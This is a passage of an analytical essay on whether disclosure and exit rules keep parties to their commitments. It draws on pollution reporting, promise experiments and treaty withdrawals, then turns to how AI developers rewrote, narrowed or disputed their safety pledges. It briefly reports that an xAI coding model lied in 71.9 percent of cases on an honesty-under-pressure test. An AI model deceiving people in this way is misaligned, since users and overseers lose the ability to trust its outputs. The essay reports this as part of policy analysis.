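Some of the figures that factories were required to report were still not useful. Factories also had to report how their output had changed since the previous year, which researchers need to know to tell whether pollution fell because production was cleaner or because factories produced less. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a factory whose output had fallen by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80, because companies had no settled method for the calculation. An AI developer's report of its computing power could cause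 the same confusion if nobody specified the units.

The inventory's own effect on pollution is harder to measure. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the chemical industry fell by nearly half over the decade that King and Lenox studied, but there are no comparable figures from before the inventory. Almost every large factory had to report, which largely removed the selection effect but also left no good comparison group.

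Share prices offer some indirect evidence. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that companies whose shares fell most when the first toxic-release figures came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Investors had apparently learned something they did not like, and the companies responded. But this pressure had limits, since other researchers have used the same data to show that toxic releases rise in years when managers cut spending on pollution control to meet profit forecasts.

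### Promises in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the selection effect by deciding who can make promises and who faces penalties. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) did this in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. They put students in groups of eight and gave each student tokens to invest, either at a fixed return or in a shared resource that paid less per token the more the group put in. As with a fishery, each student earned more by using the resource heavily, but all did badly if everyone did so. In some groups the students could talk, and in some they could pay a small fee to fine another member.

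The table shows the results for the version in which each student had 25 tokens per round. A score of 100 percent means the group earned the most it could from the shared resource.

| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain | After fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Fine but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Talk once, then fine under a system the group had chosen | 93% | 90% |

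Talk helped a great deal, although nobody could enforce the students' agreements and purely self-interested players would have ignored them. This supports Chayes and Chayes against a strict version of the economists' view. When students had fewer tokens and could do less damage by cheating, repeated talk alone brought groups close to the maximum. With more tokens, agreements often broke down. Fines without talk were nearly useless because what students spent punishing each other used up most of their gains.

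The last row needs some caution because its groups had voted to have fines. Their members broke the agreement in 4 percent of decisions. Groups that rejected fines broke theirs in 42 percent of decisions and earned 56 percent of the possible gain. Fines probably explain much of this difference, but groups that already meant to cooperate may also have been more willing to accept them, which would be another selection effect.

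Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested something closer to a reporting regime in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*. Their experiment imitated the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own climate targets and review each other's progress. Players proposed a target for their group, pledged an amount of their own money and then decided how much to contribute. Some groups also had a review, in which members could express approval or disapproval of each other but not impose a penalty. The review led players to propose higher targets and pledge more, but had little effect on what they contributed. If AI developers respond the same way, more ambitious promises after a review would be poor evidence of more careful testing.

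Students differ from companies in ways that could bias these results in either direction. They play for small sums and often talk face to face, which probably makes them more willing to keep a promise than a company whose executives answer to shareholders. But companies have reputations to protect for years, while the students' experiment ends after an hour or two. The groups of eight are about as large as the group of companies that signed the Accord. For the question of easy exit, the most important difference is that no student could leave the group and keep profiting from the others' restraint. The experiments are therefore evidence of whether members comply, but provide very little evidence of whether they would stay.

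### When disclosure made a difference

Disclosure changed conduct in these studies mainly when the people who saw the information could respond in ways that mattered to the reporting party. Investors could take their money out of a country that restricted payments or sell shares in a company that polluted. But the trade association that received the Responsible Care reports was not willing to expel members, and the players who reviewed each other's pledges could only disapprove.

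The reporting party also had to be unable to choose which facts to report. A country either restricts payments or does not, and a factory releases a certain number of pounds of a chemical. By contrast, a company that had promised "ongoing reduction" could satisfy its own report in many ways, and a power company could pick its best project. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly concludes that effective industry programmes have impartial compliance checks, often by third parties, and are backed by pressure from activists or the threat of government regulation. King and Lenox make the same point about the peer inspections of American nuclear operators, which were also overseen by a government regulator.

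The Accord is more like Responsible Care before certification than the Toxics Release Inventory, because the companies will largely decide what their controls are. An outside auditor is better than a chief executive's signature, but customers and investors cannot react to findings that go only to the company's board.

To learn whether the Accord has changed anything, researchers will also need figures from before September 2026, and the same figures from companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The signatories cannot supply the other companies' figures. State laws that require incident reports from every large developer might produce them, if they define an incident the same way for all developers.

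## What states do when they may leave

Unlike the students in Ostrom's experiments, who had to stay until the end, governments can usually leave a treaty, but they seldom do. Most treaties let a member withdraw by sending a letter of two or three paragraphs, which the other members have no power to refuse.

### How often states leave

Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau found in 2010 that 60 percent of a random sample of 142 international agreements had a withdrawal clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. In another sample, Koremenos found that 70 percent had one (*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, 2016). Only about 6 percent of the agreements in that sample had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

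Exit clauses usually require six or twelve months' notice. The departing state must still comply with the treaty during that time, and it remains responsible for earlier breaches after it leaves. Some treaties also bar withdrawal for a set period after they take effect. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, notes Koremenos's finding that notice periods tend to be longer where members have trouble enforcing the terms on each other.

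*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 times a state joined. Only 191 (3.5 percent) of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member this way. Even so, withdrawals happened regularly, about once every ten days since 1975. Older treaties lost members more often, which may mean that governments use exit partly to leave outdated agreements.

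The count covers only formal withdrawals that took effect. It leaves out governments that stopped sending their reports and those that gave notice but then changed their minds. Some of the withdrawals it includes were attempts to get weaker terms. Several Caribbean countries, for example, withdrew from a human rights treaty and then tried to rejoin with an exception for the death penalty.

International organisations show a similar pattern. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About half of the countries that left later returned. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal as a last resort in bargaining, most likely when a country's preferences have diverged from those of other members or its power is declining.

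States did not follow through on about 90 percent of their threats to leave, though some of those threats may have been sincere. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union but stayed after winning lower costs.

One departure does not usually lead to others, although a powerful country's exit makes this more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left within five years. In an earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also doubted that withdrawals generally cause an organisation to collapse. This makes the rarity of exit more puzzling, because in Barrett's model members are tempted to leave when the others will carry on without them.

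### The departures of 2025 and 2026

Several governments have recently left agreements that had seemed secure.

| Who left | What they left | Notice given | Exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Ottawa landmine convention | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Ottawa landmine convention | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Ottawa landmine convention | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
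| United States | Paris Agreement on climate change | January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| United States | UN climate convention | February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

The Ottawa convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. All five countries that left cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. They had been open about their plans. The foreign ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving in March 2025, nine months before the first exits (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least 22 member states that voiced concern. At their annual meeting the members expressed "regret", and several Latin American countries and New Zealand complained that this was too weak.

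The five countries faced little beyond criticism for leaving, and the treaty survived. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) puts the remaining membership at 162. Finland now plans to buy one million mines for €100 million. In *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, Zaghloul (2026) uses that plan to question Finland's campaign for AI controls. Leaving one arms agreement may thus make it harder for a government to promote another, though a critical article matters little to a government that fears invasion.

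Ukraine could not leave lawfully, because the convention does not let a country at war withdraw. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the convention, and the other members replied that this was not allowed either. Helfer had warned that if exit is too hard, governments may break the rules when the burden rises. But barring exit sometimes keeps a country taking part. When North Korea tried in 1997 to quit a human rights covenant that has no exit clause, the UN Secretary-General said that leaving would require every other member's consent. North Korea eventually submitted a long-overdue report and took part in its review.

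The United States announced far more exits in January 2026, when Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies. The break was smaller than it sounds. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the country belongs to were on the list. Some of the other bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states to withdraw. Leaving a UN entity means stopping participation or funding, according to IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities*, which is closer to letting a commitment lapse than to renouncing it. The United States kept its veto on the UN Security Council and the largest voting share at the World Bank.

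In September 2026 the United States also gave notice that it would quit the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which monitors whether members follow shared standards, according to the Chinese news site 环球网 (*“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会*, 2026). A government that dislikes scrutiny can leave a reporting regime as easily as it can leave the commitment the regime is meant to protect.

### Kyoto and Paris

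The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was an attempt to penalize countries that broke their climate promises. Rich countries accepted limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to give up 130 tonnes of its allowance in the following period.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to bring emissions 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they rose well above it. From 2006 its government said openly that it would miss the target. Canada could have bought credits from countries that were emitting less than their limits, which its environment minister estimated would cost about C$14 billion. Instead, it gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left the protocol on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the commitment period ended.

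Reporting therefore gave the other members years of warning, but they could do little in response because the penalty worked only on a country that stayed and accepted another limit. Canada left. Japan and Russia avoided new limits less conspicuously, by remaining members but refusing targets for the next period, so their existing limits lapsed. The amendment that created the new period came into force on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

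The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets countries choose their own targets and has no such penalty, but governments made it slow to leave. Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017, but he had to wait out a ban on leaving during the agreement's first three years, then a further year's notice (Huikuri, 2023). The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. Biden rejoined, and the United States was out for only 107 days.

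The delay worked because a new government wanted to return. It did not change the old government's views. By Trump's second term, the three-year ban had long expired. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported that a delegation from Congress went to the November climate summit in Türkiye to argue for cooperation, but the United States remained outside the agreement.

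No country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2017–2020, and the others have not retaliated by abandoning climate policy this time either. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) describes a UN report that found emissions growth slowed across the G20 large economies in 2025, with the United States as the major exception. New data centres and a cold winter helped push up American emissions, so the exit itself may not explain much of that difference. The report put more emphasis on the United States dropping its Biden-era pledge to cut emissions by 61 to 66 percent by 2035.

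The parent climate convention requires much less. According to Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026), in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, it requires an annual inventory of emissions but no cuts in pollution. The Trump administration skipped the inventory in 2025 and announced its exit from the convention in January 2026. The missing report was a warning, but it added little, since Trump had declared on his first day back in office that he was leaving the Paris Agreement.

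Although the United States no longer reports its emissions, outsiders such as UN researchers can still estimate them from figures on fuel use. They could not do the same for an AI developer that stopped disclosing its safety tests.

### New START

Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia each agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads. They exchanged data on their forces twice a year, notified each other of changes, and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides stopped inspections during the pandemic in 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them.

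In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty allowed withdrawal with three months' notice but had no clause for suspension. Russia promised to keep to the warhead limit but stopped reporting and allowing inspections, which weakened the treaty without ending Russia's membership. The United States withheld its own data in response. This is the kind of penalty that Barrett's punishers would carry out, because few states want to give information to a rival that gives none back.

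Russia lost information about American forces, which suggests that a reporting regime can itself give parties some reason to stay. A party that withholds its own report loses the others' reports, which matters if it values what they disclose. But that loss did not bring Russia back, and each side could still observe the other by satellite.

Reporting gave about six months' warning, because Russia refused inspections before it suspended the treaty. After the suspension, reporting could not reliably show whether Russia was in breach. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but that the department could not be sure.

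New START expired in February 2026. It permitted one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Putin offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year, but the two governments had made no formal agreement to do so by the time the treaty expired. Neither side had to withdraw, so a count of treaty exits would not include the end of the last limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

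### Japan and the naval treaties

The naval treaties between the world wars had a longer notice period and dealt better with competition from outsiders. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States had. Japan wanted equality, so in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

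That gave the other powers ample warning. Japan walked out of a conference in London in January 1936, but Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty two months later. They gave up limiting the total size of their fleets and instead restricted the size and guns of individual ships. They also agreed to tell each other in advance what they planned to build. The remaining parties agreed to these weaker terms because they could not safely keep limits that Japan had rejected.

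The new treaty included an escalator clause, as had the London treaty of 1930 between Britain, the United States and Japan. If an outsider built beyond the limits, a member could exceed them too after notifying the others. Members therefore didn't have to choose between falling behind and leaving. OpenAI's clause about rivals without comparable safeguards serves a similar purpose, although the naval powers had to consult each other before using theirs.

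To use the clause sensibly, members had to know what countries outside the treaty were building. Early in 1938 they asked Japan to confirm that it was not planning battleships above the treaty limit of 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, and the members treated the refusal as sufficient reason to raise the limit to 45,000 tons that June. Japan had already begun the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

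The members could not learn this from their own reports, because the party that mattered had stopped reporting when it left. An escalator clause for AI would have the same problem if the feared rival were a company or country outside the agreement. Members might relax their safeguards in response to a rumour, or keep them long after the rival had moved ahead.

When Japan left the naval treaties, it was free to build more warships, but so were its richer rivals. In 1938 the US Congress authorised a 20 percent larger navy. Japan had expected to gain by leaving, but in the long run it was worse off.

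The Ottawa convention bans anti-personnel mines and has no escalator clause, which would let members loosen their own limits in response to a rival's weapons. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states could not ask for permission to hold a limited number of mines while Russia used them, so they left altogether. Such a clause might have kept them in on weaker terms, but many members would have thought a partial ban worse than losing five countries.

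### Declarations about biology

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but has no inspectors, agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations. The declarations cover topics such as high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and, since 1991, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. A country that does not send one faces no penalty.

Participation began low and rose slowly. In 2010 only about 70 of more than 160 members submitted a declaration, and in recent years slightly more than half have done so. The others remain in the treaty and have not renounced the exchange, but they have let this commitment lapse or never took it up. A country can skip its declaration every year without telling anyone.

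A missing declaration is hard to interpret. Chayes and Chayes would point out that some governments lack the staff to gather the facts, as many did for the ozone treaty's figures. Others may think they have nothing worth reporting, or may have something to hide. When nearly half of the members don't report, no government stands out for failing to do so.

A submitted form can be uninformative too. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange while it ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. The declarations recorded that breach only after the fact. They are probably more useful to governments that have nothing to hide and want to show what their laboratories are doing.

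The convention has lost almost no members in half a century, which makes it very durable by the usual measure. But its main reporting arrangement has never come close to full participation.

### Why so few leave

States may rarely leave treaties formally because leaving harms them even when it is lawful. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, finds that other members of a treaty ratify fewer later agreements with a country that leaves it. The drop could also reflect the departing government's loss of interest in cooperation. But Schmidt argues that the damage is to relations with fellow members, and a general loss of interest would not obviously affect those relations more than others. The high rate at which states rejoin also suggests that many governments find being outside a treaty worse than they expected.

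Downs and colleagues would reply that governments stay because most treaties require little of them. The climate convention fits this account. It required no cuts, and no country left for more than three decades. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits, and Canada left within the first commitment period. The Paris Agreement fits less well, since the United States left twice although it could have stayed and chosen an easier target.

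Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than others, which is further evidence that stronger terms can keep members. However, this may be because organisations with strong powers also offer their members more, or because governments do not give such powers to an organisation they expect to leave. Tough enforcement also does not always mean that the rules are demanding.

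The exit figures cannot show whether parties stay because they value membership or because the rules burden them little. Suppose a rule leaves one party 2 units a year worse off than if it acted as it pleased, and membership is worth 10 units to it. For a second party, the burden is 0.1 and membership is worth 0.5. Both stay, so they look the same in the figures. If each burden rose by 3, the first party would still stay but the second would leave.

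Kyoto is a rough version of this test, because several countries besides Canada were heading for a shortfall. Japan, Spain and Austria bought credits to cover theirs. Spain and Austria also had obligations under European Union law, but Japan was under no such authority. It bought the credits it needed for the first period, then declined a target for the second. A party may therefore go to considerable expense to meet a commitment and still refuse to renew it.

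Selection also keeps the figures low. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa convention, so they could not leave it.

Finally, governments and companies can often escape a rule without leaving the agreement. Neither the 2023 White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments require a company to give notice. Formal exits from AI pledges may therefore be even rarer than exits from treaties, though the pledges may do little to restrain anyone.

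## What AI developers have done with their safety pledges

AI developers have had little need to withdraw formally from their safety pledges. Since 2023 they have instead rewritten some pledges, interpreted others narrowly, and in some cases published so little that nobody can tell whether they kept them.

### The promises to the White House

Fifteen companies made the 2023 commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find flaws. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and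 agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 52 percent in the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Their average in this area was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

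A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence of protecting its weights, not that it left them unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. If fourteen of the sixteen companies guarded their weights well but only three described how, the score would be about as low as the real one. Companies also have a reason to withhold details of their security, since these could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so the others could probably have said more.

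Other features of the scoring may make companies look better than they are. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms hides child sexual exploitation from investigators. The 52 percent therefore measures how much good conduct companies documented, and the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower.

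The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. The second group had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. Some of the later signatories hardly develop models and had few weights to protect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

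This looks like a selection effect, though in the opposite direction from Responsible Care, which attracted the chemical companies that polluted more. Inflection is an exception, since it signed with the first group but scored only 37 percent. No one scored the companies before July 2023, so the study cannot show whether signing changed what they did. All sixteen earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would have advertised anyway to sell their products.

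### The promises in Seoul

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. That promise was much easier to check than most of the White House promises. xAI met the deadline only with a draft that was mostly placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months late, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

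Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted twelve companies with such frameworks by March 2026. The twelve may include companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments. If the count is complete, at least four of the original sixteen signatories still had no framework more than a year after the deadline.

The companies also promised in Seoul not to deploy a model if severe risks stayed above their own limits. In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models are honest under pressure. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, which often acts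 on its own. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time, just under the limit.

Outsiders spotted this case within days because the rule was precise and the test result was public. They could do nothing further because the Seoul commitments made no one responsible for deciding whether xAI's interpretation was right.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy's commitments were conditional, so that if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. The first version committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind.

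The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out what would happen if a model needed safeguards that were not ready:

1. Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers.
2. If those were not good enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the problem was the risk of theft, it would delete the model's weights.
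3. It would pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

Anthropic's pledge had always included an exception, which Williams and Freund trace to a footnote. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to press the US government to regulate.

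In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced most of this.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a dangerous model | Withdraw the model or pause training | No general duty to pause; a public report must explain the decision to go ahead |
| What rivals do | Strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if a rival did not match them | Modest safeguards regardless of rivals; stronger ones if all relevant rivals have them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
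| Protection against theft by hostile states | A requirement for more capable future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of public safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It describes the goals in the last row as public targets rather than hard commitments.

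Anthropic's main reason was the one in Barrett's model. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons in its announcement. First, its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but they could not show that it was high either, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Third, no company could provide all the security future models would need on its own. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

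The old pledge may also have made Anthropic's own findings less reliable by giving the company a reason not to report danger. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because declaring otherwise could have forced a slowdown. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to it. To illustrate the pressure with invented numbers, suppose a pause would cost a company $1 billion, and wrongly calling a model safe would cost it $3 billion if anyone found out. The company would then expect to lose less by calling the model safe whenever it puts the chance of discovery below one in three. If the tests are as ambiguous as Anthropic describes, that chance is low.

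Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Keeping the pledge and then using its escape clause would have given Anthropic a motive to argue that its own model added little to the danger. They think it was better to be open about this, and value the new risk reports, which also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

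Critics object mainly that other people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic should not have kept a pledge that made no sense, and he credits the company for announcing the change before it had to. But he argues that Anthropic still broke its word and should bear the consequences. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The policy had always allowed revisions, but Anthropic benefited from the impression that it would not make this one.

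Williams and Freund also object that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their own pause commitments without adding any new reports. They argue that if the problem is that rivals will not follow, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that would bind them.

The critics are right that the pledge was weaker than many people believed, but it had some value. Anthropic says the policy made it develop better filters, switched on in May 2025, against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but it describes a costly action. It also fits Chayes and Chayes' idea that a rule can shape an organisation's routines without outside enforcement. The pledge worked while Anthropic could meet it at what the company called reasonable cost. Anthropic dropped it when it expected the next step to cost far more, before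 any model had forced it to choose between keeping the pledge and breaking it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Under the new policy, Anthropic will match its competitors' safeguards, and delay a highly capable model if necessary, once it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety. If every developer promised only this, none would have to go first. In the earlier example, the two developers would keep such promises if both tested their models, but also if neither did. The old policy was closer to the strategy that sustained cooperation in that example, because Anthropic would have started with strong safeguards and relaxed them only after a rival fell short.

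Anthropic still promises to delay on its own, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably powerful model. It would then delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In April 2026 the company added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither addition obliges it to pause.

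Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. Reporting could therefore help promises of this kind more than most. If developers published evidence about their safeguards that their rivals could trust, one company's report could trigger another's duty. But a developer could avoid triggering any duty simply by keeping its reports vague.

Under OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals without comparable safeguards, the company starts from its own requirements and may then adjust them on four conditions. It must first confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was less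 specific, and stated only that the company's adoption of its safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause includes the public notice required in Rosendorff and Milner's model, but not the penalty for using it. It also sets no date for restoring the old requirements, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Without a penalty, use of the clause is limited only by how rarely its conditions are met.

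They could be met quite often. Suppose a company has eight serious rivals, and each has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without comparable safeguards in any one generation of models. If the rivals act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. A clause that sounds meant for emergencies would then be available in more than half of model generations. OpenAI's third and fourth conditions would limit how far it could go, but it would also judge whether those were met.

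OpenAI's clause is therefore an escape clause in form, but adding it diluted the company's obligations by making them more conditional. Anthropic diluted its obligations more plainly in 2026. It already had an escape clause but, instead of using it, lowered the standard that the clause would have suspended.

Both companies had an argument that other industries lack. A chemical plant that cuts its pollution does some good even if its competitors do nothing, but an AI developer that slows down may expect its rivals to cause the catastrophe it was trying to prevent. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, including those that would not have slowed down anyway.

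### What outside scorekeepers found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, grades developers on their safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. They relied mainly on public documents, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The table gives some of the results.

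| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | F |
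| Mistral | – | F | F | D- | F |

The top three companies did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety, meaning their plans for controlling very capable systems. A company can evidently be fairly open about its work without a good plan for the largest danger.

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that they called this "moving the goalposts". Yet Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, still the highest. The reviewers may have had good reasons, since the index covers much more than pause pledges and Anthropic had added new reports in the meantime. Still, a company worried about its standing would have learned that it could drop its most famous commitment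 and still rank first.

The grades involve considerable judgement. Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, since their customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies and that more than half of them now take part. However, answering a survey lets a company show interest with little effort, and the companies with failing grades did not answer.

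The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for individual lapses. It tracks changes to companies' safety policies, compares those policies with what the companies release, and asks the companies for comment. Gallagher sorts the group's findings into rules that companies evaded, ignored or changed. The group investigates cases that look suspicious, so its record cannot show how often companies keep their promises.

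Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked about evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, which would mean that the public used that model for seven days before Google published an evaluation of it.

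Google may well have done the evaluations on time. The dispute arose because it had not published them, and because only Google knew which model its customers were using. When critics accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without required safeguards, it argued that its framework was ambiguous. Both companies judged themselves by their own interpretations of their own rules.

### How developers leave

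Some of the revisions Anthropic has recorded to its own safety pledges were quite small. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months, explaining that a tight schedule led to rushed and worse testing. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for each new level of danger before building models at the level below. In May, the same month it activated stricter safeguards, it narrowed the kinds of insider theft that its security had to withstand. Anthropic disclosed all of these changes and each had a plausible explanation, but each also weakened the company's commitments.

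The table groups these episodes with the others. In a disputed breach, the company still accepts the rule but disagrees about what it requires, so it has not exited.

| Episode | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval, October 2024 | Rewritten |
| Anthropic stops promising to define tests in advance, March 2025 | Rewritten |
| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals, April 2025 | Rewritten |
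| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Rewritten |
| xAI completes its framework six months late, August 2025 | Lapsed, then met |
| xAI releases a model above its honesty limit, 2025 | Disputed breach |
| Google updates Deep Think, February 2026 | Disputed breach |
| OpenAI releases a coding model, February 2026 | Disputed breach |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Rewritten |
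| Google DeepMind and Meta weaken or remove pause commitments, by July 2026 | Rewritten |
| Microsoft and Amazon do not sign the White House Accord, September 2026 | Never joined |

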